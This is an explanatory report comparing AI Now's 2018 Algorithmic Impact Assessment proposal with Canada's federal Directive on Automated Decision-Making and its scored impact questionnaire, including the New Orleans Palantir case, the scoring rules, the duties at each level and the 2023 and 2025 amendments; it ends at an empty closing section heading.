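# AI Now's 2018 Algorithmic Impact Assessment report and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

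## What did AI Now propose in 2018?

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, proposed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, in which public agencies would assess automated decision systems before using them, publish the results and let people contest them. A year later Canada's Treasury Board required federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire with the same name. Because both are abbreviated "AIA", this report calls the first the AI Now framework and the second the Canadian questionnaire.

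An automated decision system is technology that makes official decisions about people or helps officials make them. Examples include a program that assigns children to schools and a score that estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An impact assessment is a study of how a project will probably affect people or their surroundings, normally done before the project goes ahead. Practice varies a good deal between fields, but *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists ten components common to all existing kinds, including a method, assessors, public consultation, and harms and redress.

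### The authors and their audience

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, launched AI Now in November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. They wrote the proposal with Jason Schultz and Dillon Reisman. Schultz, a professor of clinical law at NYU, led the institute's law and policy work. Reisman was a technology fellow with a computer science degree, and later became a staff attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey.

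AI Now's nearest audience was New York City. In August 2017, city council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), AI Now's later account, the council dropped this requirement in December and created a task force instead. Under New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), the task force had 18 months to recommend how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could detect disproportionate effects on protected groups, and what the public should learn about each system. The city did not have to follow the recommendations. AI Now published its framework after the law was enacted in January 2018 and before the mayor announced the task force's outside members, including Whittaker,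 in May.

### The environmental model

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) based their proposal on the US environmental impact statement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must evaluate how a proposed action, such as a new highway, would affect the "quality of the human environment". They credited these statements with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about projects that take complex science to understand, but did not claim that the statements had stopped environmental damage.

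AI Now also described the assessment of a highway plan in Corpus Christi, Texas, which failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighborhood. Residents reached a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration. AI Now warned that assessors who have to guess at social effects often describe the effects on the dominant culture and miss or misread the rest. It wanted public notice and comment partly to guard against this.

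Europe's data protection impact assessment was more similar to the proposal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that finds its use of personal data to be high-risk must consult the data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues thought this insufficient for public agencies because the organization does not share the assessment with the public, no outside researcher reviews it, and the person affected has no built-in way to challenge it. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, had already proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing, and Reisman and colleagues presented their scheme as a complement that would cover every kind of agency.

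The AI Now framework has five elements:

- The agency assesses its own existing and proposed systems for their effects on fairness, justice and bias across the communities they touch.
- Outside researchers review the systems and track their effects over time.
- The agency gives public notice of its definition, its systems, its self-assessments and its plans for outside review, before it acquires a system.
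- The public comments, and the agency answers outstanding questions.
- Governments provide ways for individuals or communities to challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

The proposals have four policy goals. The public should know which systems affect their lives. Agencies should have the expertise to evaluate the systems they build or buy. Outside researchers should be able to audit those systems on an ongoing basis, and people should be able to respond to a system and, if necessary, dispute its use. A conscientious agency could meet the first two goals on its own, but the other two are harder to accept because they give outsiders some control.

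### How the process runs

An agency first publishes its definition of "automated decision system", which it may borrow from another government. It must do this at least once, even if it believes it has no such systems, so that outsiders can judge whether the definition is reasonable. It then discloses each system it uses or proposes to use, with the system's purpose and reach, the internal rules for its use, and the timetable for introducing it.

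In the next step, the self-assessment, the agency looks for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and sets out how it will address any it finds. Reisman and colleagues wanted the assessment to have enough detail for experts to scrutinize, plus a non-technical summary. They also wanted the agency to talk with the affected communities before the formal comment period and explain why the system would do them more good than harm. Agencies were to consider harms of allocation, such as a lender denying mortgages to everyone in a zip code, and harms of representation, such as Google's photo service labeling pictures of Black people as "gorillas".

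The agency would also have to plan how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months. AI Now did not ask for source code in every case, as Vacca's bill had. It thought researchers could study many systems using the inputs, the outputs and basic information about the algorithm, though agencies would often have to supply training data or a record of past decisions. AI Now was concerned with patterns across decisions. For example, an explanation of a single police stop would not have revealed that over 80 percent of the people stopped under New York's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men. A public log would show which researchers had access and why, affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted, and the findings would be made public, after an embargo if necessary.

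The public then comments, either on the whole package at once or on each part in turn. AI Now saw some advantage in settling the definition and the list of systems first. People can go to an oversight body or a court if the agency refuses, after the comments, to add a system that plainly belongs on the list, limit a vendor's excessive trade secrecy claims, or correct a poor self-assessment. AI Now also wanted a challenge to be able to stop a system that "fails to benefit affected communities", so an agency could lose without having broken any law.

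Finally, the agency renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. If little has changed, a minimal update is enough.

The most important feature of this sequence is that the agency makes all its disclosures before it finally decides to use the system, and ideally before it signs a contract, while the public and elected officials can still demand changes or stop the purchase. The same rule applies to systems acquired outside ordinary procurement. Reisman and colleagues pointed out that police departments had acquired technology through donations, private foundations and federal grants (Seattle's police got a surveillance drone this way). One weakness is that outside researchers normally get access only after deployment, so the public depends largely on the agency's own description of the system when it is easiest to stop. Researchers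 who see a neglected risk can use the comment period to ask for earlier review, but the framework does not guarantee it.

### The New Orleans example

AI Now's main example had become public about six weeks before its report was published. In February 2018, an investigation by the reporter Ali Winston, produced by Type Investigations (2018) with The Verge, revealed that the New Orleans police had been using software from the data-analysis company Palantir since 2012. Analysts used it to trace connections between people across records of gangs, ballistics, jailhouse phone calls and police encounters, and the city drew up a list of roughly 3,900 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. Palantir provided the software free, so the agreement never went through public procurement. The president of the city council, Jason Williams, had never heard of it. Two weeks after the investigation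 appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement (Type Investigations, *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program*, 2018).

City officials disputed parts of this account. In Government Technology's *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*, current and former officials described the software as mainly a faster way to search records that the police already held, and denied that its use was "predictive policing". They noted that several public documents had mentioned Palantir. But they acknowledged that two analysts had used the software to assess individuals' risk of committing or suffering gun violence.

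Reisman and colleagues argued that an assessment before deployment would have led to more rigorous review and possibly rejection. The case supports some steps of their argument more than others.

The disclosure requirement would have made the most difference. Whether or not it was free, the system would have needed a public description before Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed the agreement in February 2012, and the council would have heard of it six years earlier. But the requirement depends on how a department defines the systems it must disclose, and a department that regards its software as a search tool might well write a definition that leaves it out. The report's sample definition for a criminal justice agency covers tools that evaluate "an individual criminal defendant's risk of reoffending", which would not obviously cover a list that mixed likely shooters with likely victims. Publishing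 the definition would at least have let someone point out the gap.

A self-assessment would have had to examine the data, including the department's field interview cards, which record police encounters with residents even when no arrest follows. The police chief had made collecting cards a measure of officers' performance, and Type Investigations counted more than 70,000 of them for 2011 and 2012. Any serious check for bias would have had to include whom officers were stopping to fill them in. A research access plan would also have mattered, because Nicholas Corsaro and Robin Engel of the University of Cincinnati evaluated the city's violence reduction strategy and helped design its gang database without knowing that the database supplied data to Palantir's model.

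Public comment alone would probably have achieved less. The New Orleans council has no power to approve or refuse police contracts, so the mayor could have heard the objections and signed anyway. Only the right of challenge could have compelled the city to address them. Instead, a challenge came after the fact, in March 2018, when Kentrell Hickerson contested his convictions for racketeering and drug conspiracy on the ground that prosecutors had not disclosed Palantir material. The district attorney's office replied that the software had played no role in the case. The city extended the agreement three times, and regular reassessment under the AI Now framework would have reopened the question in public over those six years.

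In December 2020, the council went beyond assessment and passed an ordinance banning predictive policing, as The Lens reported in *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

### The problems the authors foresaw

Reisman and colleagues knew that it would be hard to define which systems should be assessed. Too broad a definition would make officials assess even the spell-checker they use on meeting notes, while too narrow a definition would miss systems that allocate school places or housing. Existing definitions don't always help. For example, the GDPR's definition of profiling concerns the evaluation of individuals, so it could miss policing tools that predict crime by location. Reisman and colleagues also wanted "system" to mean more than software, since bias can enter through the way judges or police officers supply the inputs and interpret the outputs.

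New York's experience suggests they did not exaggerate. The council had written a definition into the law, covering algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". Yet the task force, which reported in late 2019, found no quick answers on fairness, accountability or even what the term meant, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. AI Now's own wording in Richardson, from the same period, defines the systems largely by purpose: predicting, identifying, surveilling, detecting and targeting people or communities.

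AI Now worried that vendors could empty the disclosures of content by making blanket claims of trade secrecy. It accepted that some parts of a product have real commercial value, but doubted that this applied to the product's existence, the purpose of the purchase or the results of the agency's assessment. It recommended that agencies at minimum require vendors to waive secrecy over testing, validation and disparate impact in their contracts, and treat a refusal to allow outside review as a sign that the product conflicts with public accountability. It expected vendors to compete on openness once agencies demanded it. That is plausible where a city is a paying customer with a choice of suppliers, but a police department accepting free software has less to bargain with.

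AI Now wrote that without funding, outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and affected communities, while in-house auditors might come to share the interests of the agency they audit. It suggested either an independent oversight body similar to an inspector general's office or dedicated money to pay external auditors. Consulting the public also takes time and staff, which became a concern in New Orleans. Months after the Palantir agreement ended, the next mayor's administration began work on a similar tool, and the criminologist advising it proposed meetings with residents so as not to "repeat Palantir". In emails quoted in The Lens' *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract* (2018), a volunteer on the city's gun violence council replied that such meetings sounded time-intensive and painful. A city official doubted that they had the capacity to do it well.

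The last danger was that agencies would treat the assessment as a formality. Reisman and colleagues compared this to a common complaint about workplace sexual harassment training. The challenge period was meant to prevent this, because an agency has more reason to take an assessment seriously if an outsider can have it declared inadequate and the system halted. But an agency's adoption of the framework would not give a court or oversight body the power to do that. Legislators would have to grant it, and in New York they had created a task force that could only make recommendations.

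## How do Canada's Directive and its questionnaire work?

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal rule of Canada's federal government. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees departments' spending and administration, issued it under the Financial Administration Act. It took effect on April 1, 2019, and departments had to comply by April 1, 2020. Before a department starts using an automated decision system, it must complete the Canadian questionnaire, publish the result and meet the requirements for the system's impact level.

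Departments must obey a Treasury Board directive, but it is not a statute. As the lawyer Nour Mabkhout explains in *Directive* (2026), a directive tells officials how to act and gives outsiders no rights, and officials who ignore it face administrative rather than judicial penalties. Someone who is refused a benefit can ask a court to review the refusal, but generally could not sue just because the department skipped the questionnaire. The Treasury Board's main leverage is that departments need its approval for their funding. Mabkhout considers this leverage powerful, though it depends on whether ministers are willing to withhold money over an assessment.

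### Which systems the Directive covers

The Directive leaves out many federal uses of AI and covers many systems that contain no AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions. The user must be a federal department, and it must have developed or bought the system after April 1, 2020. The system must play a part in an administrative decision, replace or assist human judgment, and be in production, which means that it affects real clients. (The Secretariat is the body of civil servants that supports the Treasury Board. It wrote the Directive and maintains the questionnaire.)

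An administrative decision is one that can affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a person, including a foreigner living abroad. Examples are decisions about a permit, a benefit, entry to Canada or a government job. The Directive covers a system even if an officer makes the final decision. Such systems include software that sorts applications by complexity, estimates the probability of fraud, or summarizes a client's information for the officer who decides eligibility. Software that only matches records from several sources and presents them to the officer is also covered, so a department could not avoid the rules by calling its system a search tool, which is how New Orleans officials described Palantir's system.

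The Directive doesn't cover a program that enforces a regulation's age limit by turning away everyone under 18, because applying the limit takes no judgment. It also doesn't cover chatbots that direct people to government websites, or experiments on sample data. But it does cover a pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

About 97 institutions have to comply with the Directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, is exempt because of the law that governs it. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is not. National security systems are exempt, but the Secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can without compromising security. The April 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also excluded agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor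 General and the Privacy Commissioner.

The Directive covers a system from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies it, for example by using it on a different group of clients. Routine maintenance and security patches don't count. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception.

### How the questionnaire produces a score

The questionnaire had 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation in May 2026, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier version of the page listed 51 and 34.

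The department answers the questions itself, preferably with a team that knows the program, the data and the technology. It answers them first at the beginning of the design phase, when the result shows which duties to plan for, and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. It only has to publish the second version, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the assessment changed the design.

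Each answer to a risk question adds points, and the total is the raw impact score. The table shows the six risk areas. The last column uses the invented example of a system that approves or refuses applications for an emergency housing grant.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 12 |
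| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Explainability, learning during use, protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they can be reversed | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, quality | 16 | 55 | 30 |
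| Total | | 65 | 169 | 93 |

The impact level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. A system that scores 25% or less is at level I, which means it should have little or no impact. Level II (moderate) runs up to 50% and level III (high) up to 75%. Anything above that is level IV (very high).

The questions about data carry slightly more points than the questions about impact. A system that scored every possible point for its decision and its impact, and none elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which would put it at level II. In practice, a system with such serious effects would also score points in other areas, and it would need them to reach level III. The level therefore measures the risk of the whole project, including the sensitivity of its data, more than the harm a wrong decision would do to one person.

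The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, not knowing therefore lowers the score. That may be reasonable at the start of a project, when much is undecided, but it gives a department little reason to look for risks before the final version.

The mitigation questions are scored separately, out of 77 points. Ten are for consultation, and the other 67 are for measures to protect data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as keeping an audit trail or removing identifying details from data. The department deducts 15% from its raw impact score if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

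In practice the threshold is 62 points, which a department can reach without earning any points for consultation. Some of the other measures are already required of departments. For example, the questions on procedural fairness cover the recourse process, and the Directive requires departments to tell people about recourse.

The deduction lowers a system's level only when the raw score is close enough to the boundary with the level below. It can move a system from level II to level I if the raw score is at most about 29%, from III to II if it is at most about 59%, and from IV to III if it is at most about 88%.

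In the invented example, the 93 risk points are 55% of the maximum, which puts the system at level III. If the department also earns 64 mitigation points, or 83% of those available, it can deduct 15% of the raw score. That leaves 79.05 points, or about 47%, which lowers the system to level II. With 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at level III.

### The duties at each level

The table below follows the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the amendments the government adopted in June 2025. The adopted version numbers some clauses differently and may also differ in wording.

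| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the questionnaire result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | Same as I | Notice that also points to the published explanation | Same as III |
| Explanation | General explanation of the system, on a website | Also reasons to each client for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
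| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff can override it | Same as I | A human makes the final decision | Same as III |
| Information about recourse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and an assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for the program. It is not certain who approves level II systems. The draft names assistant deputy ministers, but Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a company that helps governments complete the questionnaire, names deputy ministers. The rule on human decisions is better supported, since Mabkhout also reports it from the adopted version.

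From level II up, departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for studying how a policy affects people of different genders, ages, races and abilities. At level III, training becomes more technical and staff must repeat it. Whatever the level, departments must also consult their lawyers before developing or buying a system, test the system for bias, monitor its results and publish information on how well it works.

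The Directive's recourse provision only requires a department to tell people how they can challenge a decision. It does not create an appeal where none exists.

For the housing grant, the most important difference between levels II and III is that level III would require an officer to make the final decision on every application. At level II the system can refuse people by itself, as long as staff check its quality and can override it. Level II also allows less technical training for staff and a simpler notice to applicants and, under the draft's rules, doesn't require the deputy head's approval. The department must still commission a peer review, complete the Gender-based Analysis Plus and give reasons to each person it refuses.

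The deduction encourages departments to do more than the minimum, and good safeguards should make errors less frequent. But a wrongful refusal is still just as serious for someone who needs emergency housing, and the lower level removes the officer who might have noticed the mistake.

### Peer review

Peer review is the main outside check on a department's answers. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses the reviewers. They can be civil servants, academics, researchers from civil society organizations or paid contractors, and they normally have at least five years of relevant experience. The Secretariat recommends experts from outside the department. It treats payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, which the department has to assess and manage.

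The reviewer first compares the questionnaire answers with the department's documents to confirm the impact level. If they don't match, the review should pause until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The reviewer then examines data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model and the department's readiness to comply with the Directive. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for this. At level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

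Before launch, the assistant deputy minister considers the reviewer's findings and the department's response. The department can reject the reviewer's recommendations if it explains why. Before the system goes into production, the department must publish the report, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. The Secretariat encourages departments to publish their responses as well, but does not require it.

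The weakness is that the score determines whether a system gets peer review, so if a department wrongly puts a system at level I, no peer reviewer will see the mistake. The mitigation deduction makes this more likely to matter. A system with a raw score of 28% is at level II and needs a review, but enough mitigation points lower its score to 23.8%, which is level I. No outside expert then has to check whether the department took the measures that earned the deduction. The department should have documentary evidence ready, but someone has to ask for it.

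### The amendments of 2023 and 2025

The Directive was originally due for review every six months, which kept it in almost constant revision. The third review led to the amendments of April 25, 2023, which lengthened the interval to two years.

The largest change in 2023 was to the Directive's scope, which had covered only services for clients outside the government. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal services such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. Departments also had to publish the questionnaire result and peer review findings before launching a system. The amendments strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanation, and added questions about the reasons for automation and its effects on people with disabilities. New systems had until October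 2023 to comply, and existing ones until April 2024.

For a fourth review, the Secretariat held five consultation sessions in December 2024 with academics, unions, civil society groups, civil servants and industry, and its survey drew more than 60 responses, according to its *Ce que nous avons entendu*. The government adopted the resulting amendments in June 2025.

Departments must now test a system for possible infringements of human rights and freedoms as well as for bias, and check its training data as well as its input data. Each new version of the questionnaire result needs formal approval. The Directive no longer defines artificial intelligence itself. Mabkhout thinks this makes it harder to read, because readers have to look up the definition in another policy. Removing the definition has little effect on the Directive's scope, which never depended on whether a system used AI.

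The Secretariat's 2024 draft would also require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. Before launching a system, departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how it met the Directive's requirements, and the Secretariat would publish an annual summary of departments' reporting. Departments would also have to notify clients about Level I systems, which the 2023 rules did not require.

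Other parts of the draft reduced departments' obligations to the public. It removed the duty to release government-owned source code, which had applied unless the code processed highly classified data or was exempt from disclosure under access-to-information law. It also removed the Directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance. But it made peer review stricter by dropping an option in the 2023 rules that let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

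According to Button, systems that departments had developed or bought before June 24, 2025 had until June 24, 2026 to comply with the amended Directive. The next review in the two-year cycle is due in 2027.

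## What did Canada take from AI Now, and what did it leave out?

Canada probably took the name of its questionnaire, some of its stated goals and some of the Directive's wording from AI Now. The scores and impact levels seem to come from the Secretariat's own work, which began before AI Now published its proposal. Canada left out the parts of the AI Now framework that let outsiders comment on a system before an agency commits to it, study it once it is running, and challenge the assessment itself.

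### The evidence of influence

In 2017 the Secretariat began drafting a white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada* (Government of Canada, 2018), and opened the draft to outside contributors. Michael Karlin, an adviser who helped develop the questionnaire, recalled in Accenture's *Exploring AI in Government Ep 4* (2019) that about 255 people from universities, civil society and industry took part. According to the paper's version history, the drafters removed a "risk test" from an early draft in November 2017 because it belonged in a directive.

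The finished white paper promised a tool to help departments judge how far to automate a program, and suggested linking governance rules to the tool's "risk score". The paper noted that many federal institutions already scored the risk of providing a service to a particular client.

AI Now first set out its proposal in a short online post in February 2018. A press report that the AI Now Institute reproduced called the proposal "essentially an environmental impact report for automated software used by governments". The full report by Reisman and colleagues followed on April 9. Karlin's *Deploying AI responsibly in government*, published in Policy Options in February 2018, said there had been calls, "most notably from the AI Now Institute", for limits on AI in public decisions that affect health, welfare or liberty. Karlin therefore knew of the institute's work by then, but the article did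 not mention impact assessments.

The Secretariat produced its first algorithmic impact assessment in March 2018, according to a 2019 article by McKelvey and MacDonald, as summarized in Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au sein du gouvernement canadien*. It could therefore have borrowed from AI Now's February post, but the April report could only have influenced later versions. The March version assessed a system's effects on people, effects on government institutions, data management, complexity and fairness. Fairness was also central to AI Now's proposal, which was not organized around these five parts.

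The similarities are clearer in a paper from later in 2018 by Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Secretariat. Corriveau, in *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, asked for help with the tool from researchers at NIPS, a machine learning conference. One of its goals was to "increase capacity to evaluate the impact of automated decision systems", including "potential procedural fairness violations". AI Now had wanted to increase agencies' "expertise and capacity to evaluate the systems they build or procure", so that they could anticipate problems such as "due process violations". (Procedural fairness is roughly the Canadian equivalent of due process.)

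Corriveau also wanted to open systems to "public consultation and external review", which AI Now's goals also cover. Corriveau's only goal without a counterpart in AI Now's list was to recommend suitable governance and oversight for each system. Corriveau cited no source for any of the goals.

The most specific match is between the Directive's scope and AI Now's sample definitions. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Strengthening Government’s Directive on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2019 version of the Directive applied to "any system, tool, or statistical models used" for administrative decisions about clients, whether the technology made the decision or only recommended one. AI Now's sample definitions begin "systems, tools, or statistical models used to". Both phrases have the same three nouns in the same order, and the Directive's awkward switch from singular to plural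 is what one would expect if someone had adapted a plural original.

The term "automated decision system" is weaker evidence of AI Now's influence. The white paper mostly used "automated decision support", and the Secretariat later adopted the term AI Now used, but New York City's law had used it too.

None of these Canadian documents credits AI Now with the idea of the assessment. Karlin did not mention AI Now when he described the Directive's origins in 2019. Benoit Deshaies, acting director for data and AI at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, did not mention it either in his 2022 presentation of the questionnaire to a UK parliamentary group's event, recorded in the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*. The Secretariat's current page about the tool credits "best practices" and consultation without naming a source.

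Older kinds of assessment could explain why both schemes assess a system before launch, but not why they share a name, similar goals and the phrase about statistical models. AI Now acknowledged drawing on environmental, human rights, privacy and data protection assessments. Canadian officials knew privacy impact assessments well. The white paper told departments to update theirs when they added AI to a program, and Corriveau contrasted the new electronic survey with the "text-heavy approaches" of the past. Most likely, the Secretariat was already building a risk test and took the name and some of the language from AI Now.

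### The two schemes compared

*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a 2021 academic paper, describes the Canadian questionnaire as a "checklist-style version" of an algorithmic impact assessment. The table shows the many other differences.

| | AI Now framework | Canada's Directive and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the systems covered | Each agency, subject to public comment | The Treasury Board, for all departments |
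| When the public learns of a system | Before the agency decides to use it | Before launch |
| Self-assessment | A detailed study of possible harms, with a plain summary | Set questions with scored answers |
| Outside review | Researchers get continuing access to the running system | Experts chosen by the department review it before launch, from level II up |
| Public comment | Required, and the agency must respond | Not required, though consultation earns mitigation points |
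| Challenge | Against the assessment or the use of the system | Against a decision, where recourse exists |
| Renewal | Regularly, with new comment and challenge periods | On a schedule, and when the system changes |

A single definition prevents a department from writing one that leaves out its own software, as the New Orleans police might have done. But if the central definition misses a kind of system, any department can use that kind of system without an assessment. Karanicolas's *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* (2019), written within weeks of the Directive taking effect, called for a wider scope. Karlin said that the drafters had deliberately started small, leaving out national security so that they could try the rules mainly on social services, whereas AI Now's main example was police software. In 2022, after people raised concerns about algorithms that evaluated job candidates, Deshaies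 recommended extending the Directive to decisions about government employees. The government made this change in 2023.

AI Now wanted disclosure while the agency could still decide against the system. The 2021 text of the Directive (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) required departments to complete the questionnaire before launch but set no deadline for publishing the result. The Secretariat's own *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later listed the timing of release among the Directive's challenges. Departments must now publish the result before launch, but by then they may already have signed the contract, built the system and trained the staff. For example, a tenants' group that objected to the housing grant system described earlier might first read about the system when canceling it would mean writing off most of the cost.

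AI Now wanted agencies to argue that a system would benefit the affected communities overall. Canadian departments assess their own systems by answering a questionnaire that covers the systems' effects, but they don't have to make that argument. Corriveau also thought an assessment could be evidence of due diligence and so might limit the government's liability, which was not among AI Now's goals. That gives a department a reason to complete the questionnaire, but not necessarily to look for problems it would rather not record.

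Andrew Selbst, whose earlier proposal for predictive policing was cited by AI Now, examined such incentives in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argued that an assessment relies on information that only a project's creators have, so they inevitably have some discretion over it. He was writing mainly about technology companies, but a Canadian department that scores its own system has similar discretion.

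Selbst also considered open-ended questions important in an assessment. A set question covers only problems that someone anticipated. In New Orleans, a question about the quality of police data might have revealed missing or outdated records, but probably not that the police chief judged officers by how many interview cards they filled in. An open question gives the agency a chance to mention this, although an evasive agency could write a long answer that leaves it out.

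**Outside review.** Canada improved on the timing of AI Now's proposed review. Canadian peer reviewers finish before a system launches, whereas AI Now's researchers would normally get access only afterward. But according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), the peer reviewers work mainly from the questionnaire and its supporting documents, not from the record of a running system. AI Now also wanted affected communities to help frame the researchers' questions.

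The Secretariat's worry about fraud may partly explain this difference. Karlin warned in Policy Options that people could manipulate an algorithm if the government disclosed too much about it. This is a good reason not to publish a fraud detection model, but it doesn't justify keeping qualified researchers away from it. The white paper suggested that an expert oversight body could have access to algorithms that the government could not fully disclose to the public, but the Directive did not create such a body.

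**Public comment.** The Secretariat consulted widely on the Directive, drafting it in a public Google document where, Karlin recalled, people could watch officials type and leave suggestions. But the Directive doesn't require departments to consult the public on the systems they build. According to Université Laval's summary, most of the people who commented in 2018 were experts, and they could discuss only general rules. Someone who depends on a particular benefit is more likely to comment on a proposal to automate it. The questionnaire does ask about consultation, and Deshaies said it could support discussions with the people affected, but a department can launch a system without consulting them.

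Canada's recourse provision covers decisions about individuals, whereas AI Now proposed letting people challenge the assessment or the use of the system. Under Canada's directive, an applicant refused a housing grant must be told how to contest the refusal, and may get the money if the department was wrong. Under AI Now's proposal, a tenants' group could argue that the department had failed to check whether the system wrongly refused refugees, and ask an oversight body or court to stop the department from using it, even if no refugee had yet appealed.

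Neither kind of challenge can replace the other. Successful appeals may correct individual errors while the system goes on making them, particularly if most people don't appeal. But someone who needs emergency housing can't wait for a dispute about an assessment to end. AI Now was less firm about individual appeals, suggesting only that an agency "might want to" explain them where appropriate.

Karanicolas wanted Canada to add a formal procedure for individuals and communities to complain about biased or other problematic results. The Secretariat had noticed the same gap, writing in its white paper that no organization had a clear mandate to handle complaints about biased data or the design of algorithms. It also recommended that anyone refused by an automated system be able to have a human reconsider the application. The Directive's duty to tell people about existing recourse is weaker than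 this recommendation.

In 2021, a Canadian department had to update its assessment of a system only when the system's functions or scope changed. This rule could miss problems that arise while the software stays the same, for example if a housing shortage brings in applicants unlike those in the training data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat later required departments to review assessments on a schedule as well. This is closer to AI Now's proposal, but the requirement doesn't set an interval, such as two years, and a review doesn't reopen public comment or allow a new challenge.

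### What Canada added

AI Now proposed much the same process for every system that met an agency's definition, while Canada made the duties depend on a system's impact level. Karlin explained why by comparing a campsite booking with a quarantine order. Both are government decisions, but a mistake about the campsite is unlikely to threaten anyone's rights. An early draft of the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* was more lenient on minor systems than the later rules and required no special approval at level I.

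Corriveau called scoring "our greatest challenge" and reported that the Secretariat had developed two methods, neither of them optimal. Corriveau hoped researchers would suggest alternatives and try the questionnaire on as many examples as possible, to see whether it gave sensible levels. AI Now avoided this difficulty by not scoring anything, but its framework could treat a minor system more lightly only by leaving it out of the definition.

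Canada also made its assessment compulsory and gave departments a deadline, while AI Now's report was only a proposal. Deshaies considered the requirement critical because departments would otherwise be tempted to skip the work to save time or money. The Directive is still an internal rule, and Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making* discusses it as soft law rather than legislation.

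### The case for the Canadian design

A common set of questions lets people compare systems across government. Corriveau wanted researchers and civil society to be able to see which decisions departments were automating and how the systems differed. AI Now also thought agencies should standardize their assessments to make them comparable, but its framework left each agency to define its systems and design its own assessment. Because the Directive applies to about 97 institutions, that approach could have produced a different definition for each one. Karanicolas wanted a complaints procedure, but still called the Directive's transparency provisions "a game-changer" for public debate.

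The questionnaire was also meant to be quick. An early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions and took an estimated 35 minutes to complete. It gave the department a detailed score sheet showing which answers had added risk. Officials could use it as often as they liked while developing a system, so they could see at once how a design change would affect their duties. A process with public comment and a challenge period could take months, which is hard to justify for a system that, for example, books campsites.

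The thirty-five minutes covered only filling in the form. By 2022 Deshaies was saying that to complete the assessment properly, a department needed a team that included developers, lawyers, privacy specialists and the people who would operate the system. The Secretariat had just issued guidance on what information to collect beforehand. The tool has since grown to 106 questions.

Other governments have found Canada's design easy to borrow. Deshaies said that Uruguay had translated the questionnaire into Spanish and adapted some of the questions, and Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2022 event, had based a bill in the UK Parliament on the Directive. A government can adopt a questionnaire without creating an oversight body, paying outside researchers or giving anyone a new right to sue. AI Now's proposal is harder to copy because it needs all three to work as intended.

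## What have evaluations found about the Canadian tool in use?

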